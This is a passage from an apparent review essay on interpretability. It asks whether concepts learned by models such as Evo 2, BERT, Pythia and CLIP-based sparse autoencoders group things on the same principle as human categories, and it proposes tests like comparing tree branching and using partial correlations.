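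Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, show what such a test could look like, although they examined a model's use of single amino acids and not an unmatched feature. Biologists did not know what the human protein TMEM68 does until 2023, when experiments showed that it makes a type of fat and stops working if one particular amino acid changes. RumiFold, a chat model that Lu and colleagues had trained to predict protein structures, was given no labels for the protein's function or active site. When it described the function, it relied more on that amino acid than on any of the other 323. Erasing the amino acid from the model's memory lowered its probability that the protein is an enzyme from 0.85 to 0.65.

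They don't call this a discovery, because comparing the protein with related enzymes would suggest the same amino acid. They also chose this case themselves. Across 369 other enzymes, the model's attention predicted the active site only about as well as how deeply each amino acid is buried. But the case did follow the order of events that a convincing test requires, in which the model isn't given the labels and the answer comes from a laboratory. The binding sites that Simon and Zou proposed have not yet been tested this way.

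Two studies tested concepts without relying on anyone to recognise them. In the chess study, the student network improved on positions it had not seen, and the grandmasters improved without learning what the concepts were. In the hospital study by Holland and colleagues, a feature of medical scans that still has no good description predicted disease in new patients. Researchers could test these concepts without naming them because each study had an outcome to measure, either a strong move or a later diagnosis. A cluster of words in BERT has no such obvious outcome, which may be why researchers have relied so heavily on people to judge whether it means anything.

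## Whether a match shows the same organising principle

A latent concept can match a human class even if the model grouped its members for a different reason. Suppose a cluster contains 50 words ending in "-est", of which 47 are superlatives such as "tallest" and the other three are "honest", "modest" and "earnest". Its purity for superlatives is 94%, which passes the 90% threshold that Dalvi and colleagues used, but the model may have grouped the words by spelling. The informative words are the few that belong in one grouping but not the other. Grouping by grammar would include "worst" and leave out "honest", while grouping by spelling would do the reverse.

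Suppose that a model puts each word where its principle requires 90% of the time, independently of the other words. Both principles put "tallest" in the cluster, so finding it there doesn't change the odds between them. Finding "worst" there is nine times as likely if the principle is grammar. If $g$ of the words that distinguish the principles go where grammar puts them and $s$ go where spelling puts them, then

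$$\frac{P(\text{grammar}\mid\text{cluster})}{P(\text{spelling}\mid\text{cluster})}=9^{\,g-s}\times\frac{P(\text{grammar})}{P(\text{spelling})} .$$

Three such words in favour of grammar and none against it multiply the odds for grammar by 729, but a thousand more words like "tallest" would not change the odds.

The cases that show which principle a model uses can be very rare. Sorting animals by likeness or by descent puts most of them in the same groups, though crocodiles are an exception. A model that sorted animals by body shape might group the roughly 90 species of whale and dolphin with the roughly 35,000 species of fish. That cluster would have a purity of 99.7% for fish.

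### A tree of life in a DNA model

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, learned by predicting the next letter in DNA sequences. Its training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). This task doesn't require a model to classify species, but in 2025 Goodfire, an interpretability company, reported in *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* that the model arranges bacteria by how closely they are related.

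*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026), an independent attempt to repeat the work, describes the method:

1. Take more than 2,400 species of bacteria from the Genome Taxonomy Database, which includes a family tree.
2. From each genome, sample stretches of 4,000 letters that add up to about 5% of the whole.
3. Run each stretch through Evo 2 and record the vectors in layer 24 of 32. Keep only the last 2,000 letters, for which the model has enough context.
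4. Average these vectors to get one vector per species.
5. For each pair of species, compare the distance between their vectors with their distance on the tree, which is the total length of the branches connecting them.

The simplest way to compare two vectors is by the angle between them. That angle can be misleading if the vectors lie on a curved surface, just as a straight tunnel from London to Sydney would be much shorter than any route over the ground. Goodfire therefore linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the shortest path along the links, which approximates distance along the surface. It also trained a linear projection that reduces each vector to fewer numbers, so that the angles between the reduced vectors fit the distances on the tree as closely as possible. The reproduction reduced each vector to ten numbers.

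| Distance between vectors | Correlation with the tree, Goodfire | Correlation with the tree, reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Angle (rank correlation) | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Path along the surface | 0.78 | 0.379 |
| Angle after the trained projection | 0.98 | 0.504 |

The reproduction showed the same pattern but much weaker correlations. Two participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, did the work in four and a half days. Their 2,458 species came from only three portions of Evo 2's training data, so they may have sampled some branches of the tree far more densely than others. They also had to guess settings that Goodfire's post didn't give. The gap is harder to explain because they trained and tested their projection on the same species, which normally raises a score, whereas Goodfire tested its projection on branches held out of training.

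According to the reproduction, the data from a later stage of Evo 2's training includes tags every 131,000 letters that name the organism's domain, phylum and so on. The ARENA participants kept these tags out of the model's input, but Evo 2 may have been exposed to them during training. If so, it could have learned part of the taxonomy from human labels rather than from DNA.

### Composition or descent

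Critics accept that one can read evolutionary distance from Evo 2's vectors, but they doubt that the model represents descent. If evolution consisted only of single-letter changes and no position ever changed twice, even vectors that merely copied the genomes would match the tree perfectly. Each vector would have four coordinates per position, with a 1 for the letter that occurs there and 0s for the other three. The squared distance between two vectors would be twice the number of positions at which the genomes differ, and that number would equal the total number of changes on the branches between them.

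Goodfire's averaging prevents this kind of letter-by-letter comparison, but it preserves overall statistics of the genome, such as the frequencies of short strings of letters and the GC content (the share of letters that are G or C, which ranges from about 25% to 75% in most bacteria). Close relatives tend to have similar statistics, so a model that represented only these would still put many relatives near one another. These statistics also help to predict the next letter, so training encourages Evo 2 to represent them whether or not it represents descent.

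*Deep Generative Models for Phylogenetic Inference with Complex Evolutionary Processes* (2026), which trains a network to infer family trees, ran into a simple version of this problem. If the vector at each position represents only the letter there, the average over all positions contains only the base composition, meaning the proportion of each letter. The composition there was nearly the same for every species, so averaging left almost nothing to tell them apart. The paper solved this by comparing species position by position before averaging. Composition varies much more among thousands of bacteria, so it could account for part of Goodfire's correlation.

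Some bacteria could help to distinguish between the two explanations. *Buchnera*, which lives inside aphids, is a fairly close relative of *E. coli*, but its genome composition is closer to that of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a much more distant relative. About 26% of the *Buchnera* genome is G or C, compared with 33% for *S. aureus* and 51% for *E. coli*. Testing which of the two Evo 2 places *Buchnera* closer to would be more informative than adding hundreds of species that composition and ancestry group in the same way.

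Goodfire's test on held-out branches shows that the projection did not just memorise particular species. But a projection that relied on composition would also work fairly well on new branches, because composition follows descent there too. GC content is a single number and could hardly produce a correlation of 0.98 by itself. The frequencies of short strings contain much more information, and nobody can tell from the correlation alone how much of it is due to them.

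### Comparing branches instead of distances

Critics propose building a tree from the model's vectors and comparing its branching with that of the accepted tree. This is a stronger test than comparing distances, which can agree almost perfectly even when the branching is wrong. This can happen when species A and B form one branch of the true tree, C and D form the other, and C and D have changed much more than A and B.

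| Pair | Distance on the true tree | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 2 |
| A and C | 11 | 10 |
| B and D | 11 | 10 |
| A and D | 11 | 11 |
| B and C | 11 | 11 |
| C and D | 18 | 19 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.99, but neighbour joining, a standard method for building a tree from distances, would return the wrong tree from the model's distances. With four species, it selects the pairing whose two within-pair distances have the smallest sum. On the true tree, pairing A with B and C with D gives 20, and either alternative gives 22. In the model, that pairing gives 21, but pairing A with C and B with D gives 20. The correlation mostly reflects the large differences between 2, 11 and 18, while the branching depends on differences of one or two units.

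The usual way to compare two trees is the Robinson–Foulds distance. Cutting an internal branch of a tree divides the species into two sets, and the measure counts the divisions that occur in only one of the trees. A fully branched, unrooted tree of $n$ species has $n-3$ internal branches, so the normalised distance is

$$\frac{\text{divisions found in only one tree}}{2(n-3)} .$$

The distance is 0 for trees with the same branching and 1 for trees with no division in common. In the example above, each tree has one division and the two divisions differ, so the distance is 1 even though the correlation is 0.99.

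Ektefaie, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models*, ran this test on proteins. They took vectors from four protein models and Evo 2, calculated the distances between the vectors, and built trees from those distances by neighbour joining. They then compared these trees with 1,533 published trees and 9,586 trees of gene families. None of the models did better than Hamming distance, which counts the positions at which two sequences differ. Ektefaie and colleagues conclude that predicting likely amino acids does not by itself teach a model how sequences are related.

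This result weakens the claim that models routinely learn evolutionary trees, but it doesn't refute Goodfire's finding. A single protein contains much less information than a sample of a whole genome. Ektefaie and colleagues also compared vectors directly, without first training a projection to pick out descent. To settle the question for bacteria, someone would have to build a tree from Goodfire's averaged vectors.

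Ektefaie and colleagues also trained a model, Phyla, to pair sequences correctly in sets of four. It beat the next-best protein model by 9% at reconstructing trees, although conventional software remained more accurate. One principle can easily stand in for another, as similarity did for descent in Phyla's training. The training target came from distances based on the share of matching positions, and using distances from actual trees instead brought no significant gain. When the team used Phyla to build a tree of life, the result departed from the accepted branching and reflected differences in function. They take this as evidence that Phyla captures true biological structure. It may do so, but a test of descent should count a grouping by function as a mistake.

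### Membership and typicality

Everyday categories have no family tree to check against, but people judge more than which things belong to them. In experiments from the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. She proposed that people organise categories around such typical examples. If so, a model that groups things on the same principle should also represent the robin as more central to the category than the penguin.

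*From Tokens to Thoughts* tested membership and typicality using 34 categories from three of these classic studies. Its membership score is corrected for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers, and a large version of BERT reached 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of static embeddings, scored about as high as far newer models. The exact level of agreement is uncertain because the paper gives an average of about 0.45 for input-layer vectors, but an appendix lists no score above 0.3 for them.

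For typicality, the study measured how similar the vector for an item such as "robin" is to the vector for its category, "bird", and correlated this similarity with people's ratings. The table gives the results for static vectors on the three sets of ratings. The study used only the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

| Model | Rosch, 1973 | Rosch, 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978 |
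|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, text half | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

In the layer where BERT-large's clusters best matched the human categories, its correlations with typicality were only −0.12, 0.15 and 0.03. CLIP's correlations fell as well. A layer can therefore separate birds from furniture while barely reflecting which birds people consider typical. We would expect this if the models reached similar groups on a different principle from people's.

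Weak correlations don't prove that the principle is different, however. People rate 3 as a better example of an odd number than 447, although both are odd for the same reason, so typicality doesn't always show what defines a category. An item's similarity to the category's name is also a doubtful measure of typicality, since people may write "robin" and "bird" in different sentences.

The study also argues that people and models organise categories for different ends, with models favouring compression and people keeping richer detail. It scores a set of clusters by

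$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2 ,$$

where lower is better. The term $I(X;C)$ is the number of bits that an item's cluster reveals about which item it is. For eight items in two clusters of four, it is one bit. The other term is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its cluster, $\bar e_c$. Clusters from the models scored better than human categories throughout. But K-means is designed to minimise that squared distance, and the vectors are the model's own. Human categories would probably lose this comparison even if people organised them just as efficiently in their own minds.

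In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) found much closer agreement with people by looking at individual neurons. The Apple team studied three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. For each concept, such as "cat", they generated 400 sentences about it and took 1,000 about other things, then tested how well each neuron's activity separated the two sets. They classed a neuron as an expert on the concept if its average precision was above 0.5, compared with about 0.29 for guessing.

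The similarity of two concepts was the intersection over union of their sets of experts, the measure that Network Dissection applied to image regions. If "cat" had 1,200 experts and "dog" 1,000, with 600 in common, their similarity would be 600/1,600, or 0.375. Over 1,000 pairs of words, these similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.70 in the smallest model and 0.79 in the largest. Agreement among people was 0.84. For similarities between the vectors of single words, the correlation with human ratings never exceeded 0.25.

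The two studies are compatible, because judging how similar a cat is to a dog differs from judging how typical a cat is as an animal. The methods also differ in ways that favour the neurons. Each set of experts reflects hundreds of sentences, whereas a single word gives the model no context. Sentences about cats and dogs share many other words, such as "pet" and "fur", so neurons that respond to those words would make the two concepts look alike. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not switch neurons on or off to see what they do.

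They also looked for signs of a hierarchy. In the largest model, 42% of the experts that "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" all share are also experts on "animal". Pairing "animal" with the members of a random category, such as clothing, gave about 8%. For sports the figures were 76% and 13%. The model clearly connects general words with the specific ones beneath them. But to show that it represents a dog as a kind of animal, and not just as something that comes up when people write about animals, one would need to test things that are related to animals but aren't animals, such as saddles.

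### What a hierarchy of features should do

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for features to form a hierarchy, in which a general parent feature has more specific child features beneath it. In the paper's examples, a parent feature for tennis has a child feature for tennis rackets.

| Requirement | What it means in the example |
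|---|---|
| Interpretability | People can understand each feature |
| Abstractness | The racket feature is more specific than the tennis feature |
| Sibling similarity | Features for rackets and serves both have to do with tennis |
| Activation implication | Whenever the racket feature is active, so is the tennis feature |
| Activation dominance | The tennis feature is usually at least as active as the racket feature |
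| Frequent refinement | When the tennis feature is active, at least one of its children usually is too |
| Conditional correlation | The tennis feature tends to be more active when its children are |

Activation implication expresses the logic of "is a". If every robin is a bird, a robin feature should never be active without the bird feature. SAEs often break this rule through absorption, in which a specific feature is active in place of its more general parent. This happens because SAEs are trained to use few features. To rebuild the vector for a picture of a tennis racket, an SAE could use one feature for tennis and another for rackets. But if the racket feature also includes whatever tennis pictures have in common, the SAE needs only that one, and the tennis feature can stay inactive.

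The tennis feature then means "tennis without a visible racket" rather than "tennis". Suppose 300 of 1,000 tennis pictures show a racket. The feature is active on the other 700 and nothing else, so its purity for tennis is 100%. A researcher who matched by purity would find a perfect match, although the feature is inactive whenever a picture shows a racket, one of the clearest signs of tennis. From its coverage of 70%, the researcher could tell that the feature misses some tennis pictures, but not that all of those pictures show rackets.

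Grandien and colleagues tested six kinds of SAE on vectors from three image models, including CLIP. Most kinds of SAE don't come with a hierarchy, so the researchers used 500,000 pictures to build one, checking which features tend to be active whenever another is, and evaluated it on 500,000 more. Ordinary SAEs did well on abstractness and sibling similarity, and about a third of their features fitted into a hierarchy, mostly with just two levels. Activation strengths were much less consistent. Even when parent and child were both active, the parent was often weaker when the child was stronger, which the researchers call soft absorption.

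Building the hierarchy into the SAE did not solve the problem. In the design by Muchane and colleagues, a child feature can operate only when its more general parent is active, so activation implication holds automatically. On images, however, the children tended to be more abstract than their parents or had no clear meaning. A structure can thus satisfy the formal rule for "is a" while its contents make no sense. An SAE that applies several limits on the number of active features at once did better and produced up to about six levels.

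Some of the hierarchies followed an unexpected principle. In one, a general feature for "pool" included swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. These look nothing alike, but CLIP learned from captions, and English uses "pool" for both the game and the water. Another hierarchy grouped angels with birds, presumably because both have wings and feathers. It also placed eggs beneath chickens, although an egg isn't a kind of chicken. Grandien and colleagues allow such links because they define a child as any more specific property within the scope of its parent. Their measures therefore can't distinguish kinds from parts, products or things that share a name.

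The explanation for the pool example can be tested on DINOv2, another of the three image models, which learned from pictures without captions. If the grouping comes from the English word, it should be missing from DINOv2's features. It should also be missing from the features of a model trained on captions in a language with separate words for the two meanings of "pool".

### Tests built around disagreement

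A researcher who can't find enough natural cases like *Buchnera* can make some. Most amino acids can be spelled in several ways in DNA. Alanine can be GCA, GCC, GCG or GCT. The researcher could rewrite the genes of *E. coli* with spellings that use less G and C, which changes the composition but leaves the proteins the same. If Evo 2's vector for the rewritten genome moved towards *Staphylococcus*, composition would matter more than the proteins' history. The researcher could also shuffle the letters of a genome, which preserves composition and destroys everything else. If the shuffled genome stayed close to its original relatives, composition alone would be enough to explain its position. Both edits produce DNA unlike anything in nature, and that unfamiliarity might also affect the model's vectors.

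Researchers can also measure rival principles separately and compare the model with each. *Discovering Novel Biological Traits From Images Using Phylogeny-Guided Neural Networks* (2023) did this for a network trained on pictures of species, comparing its distances with one set based on evolutionary history and another based on bodily form. The second set partly used evolutionary history too, which makes the results harder to tell apart. When two principles overlap, a partial correlation estimates what one adds to the other. Let $r_{md}$ be the correlation between the model's distances and descent, $r_{mc}$ the correlation between the model's distances and composition, and $r_{cd}$ the correlation between composition and descent. Then

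$$r_{md\cdot c}=\frac{r_{md}-r_{mc}\,r_{cd}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{mc}^2)(1-r_{cd}^2)}} .$$

If these correlations are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the partial correlation is only 0.15, so most of the match with descent would come from composition. The calculation can control only for alternative principles that someone has measured. For example, Evo 2 might place *Buchnera* with *E. coli* because their genes are similar, a third principle that also usually agrees with descent.

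Artificial histories avoid some of this difficulty because the researcher decides how the principles relate. *Learning Deep Phylogeny Through Epistasis-Aware Geometry* (2026) built neighbour-joining trees from a model's internal distances and compared their branching with a known tree. The study's combined measure, which added the share of positions at which sequences differ to the model's distances, preserved the rate of lineage splitting better than the model's distances alone. Researchers could also simulate lineages whose composition drifts independently of their branching, so that no model could recover the tree from composition.

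Researchers can test language models with stories instead of edited genomes. Psychologists have told children about a raccoon that doctors altered until it looked and smelled like a skunk, and then asked which animal it was. Younger children tended to say it was a skunk, while older ones more often said it was still a raccoon. A researcher could give a language model a similar story about two other animals, since the model has probably read about the original experiment, and check whether its vector for the altered animal is closer to its vector for the original animal or for the one it was made to resemble. Mentioning both animals equally often would keep the repetition of a name from deciding the result.
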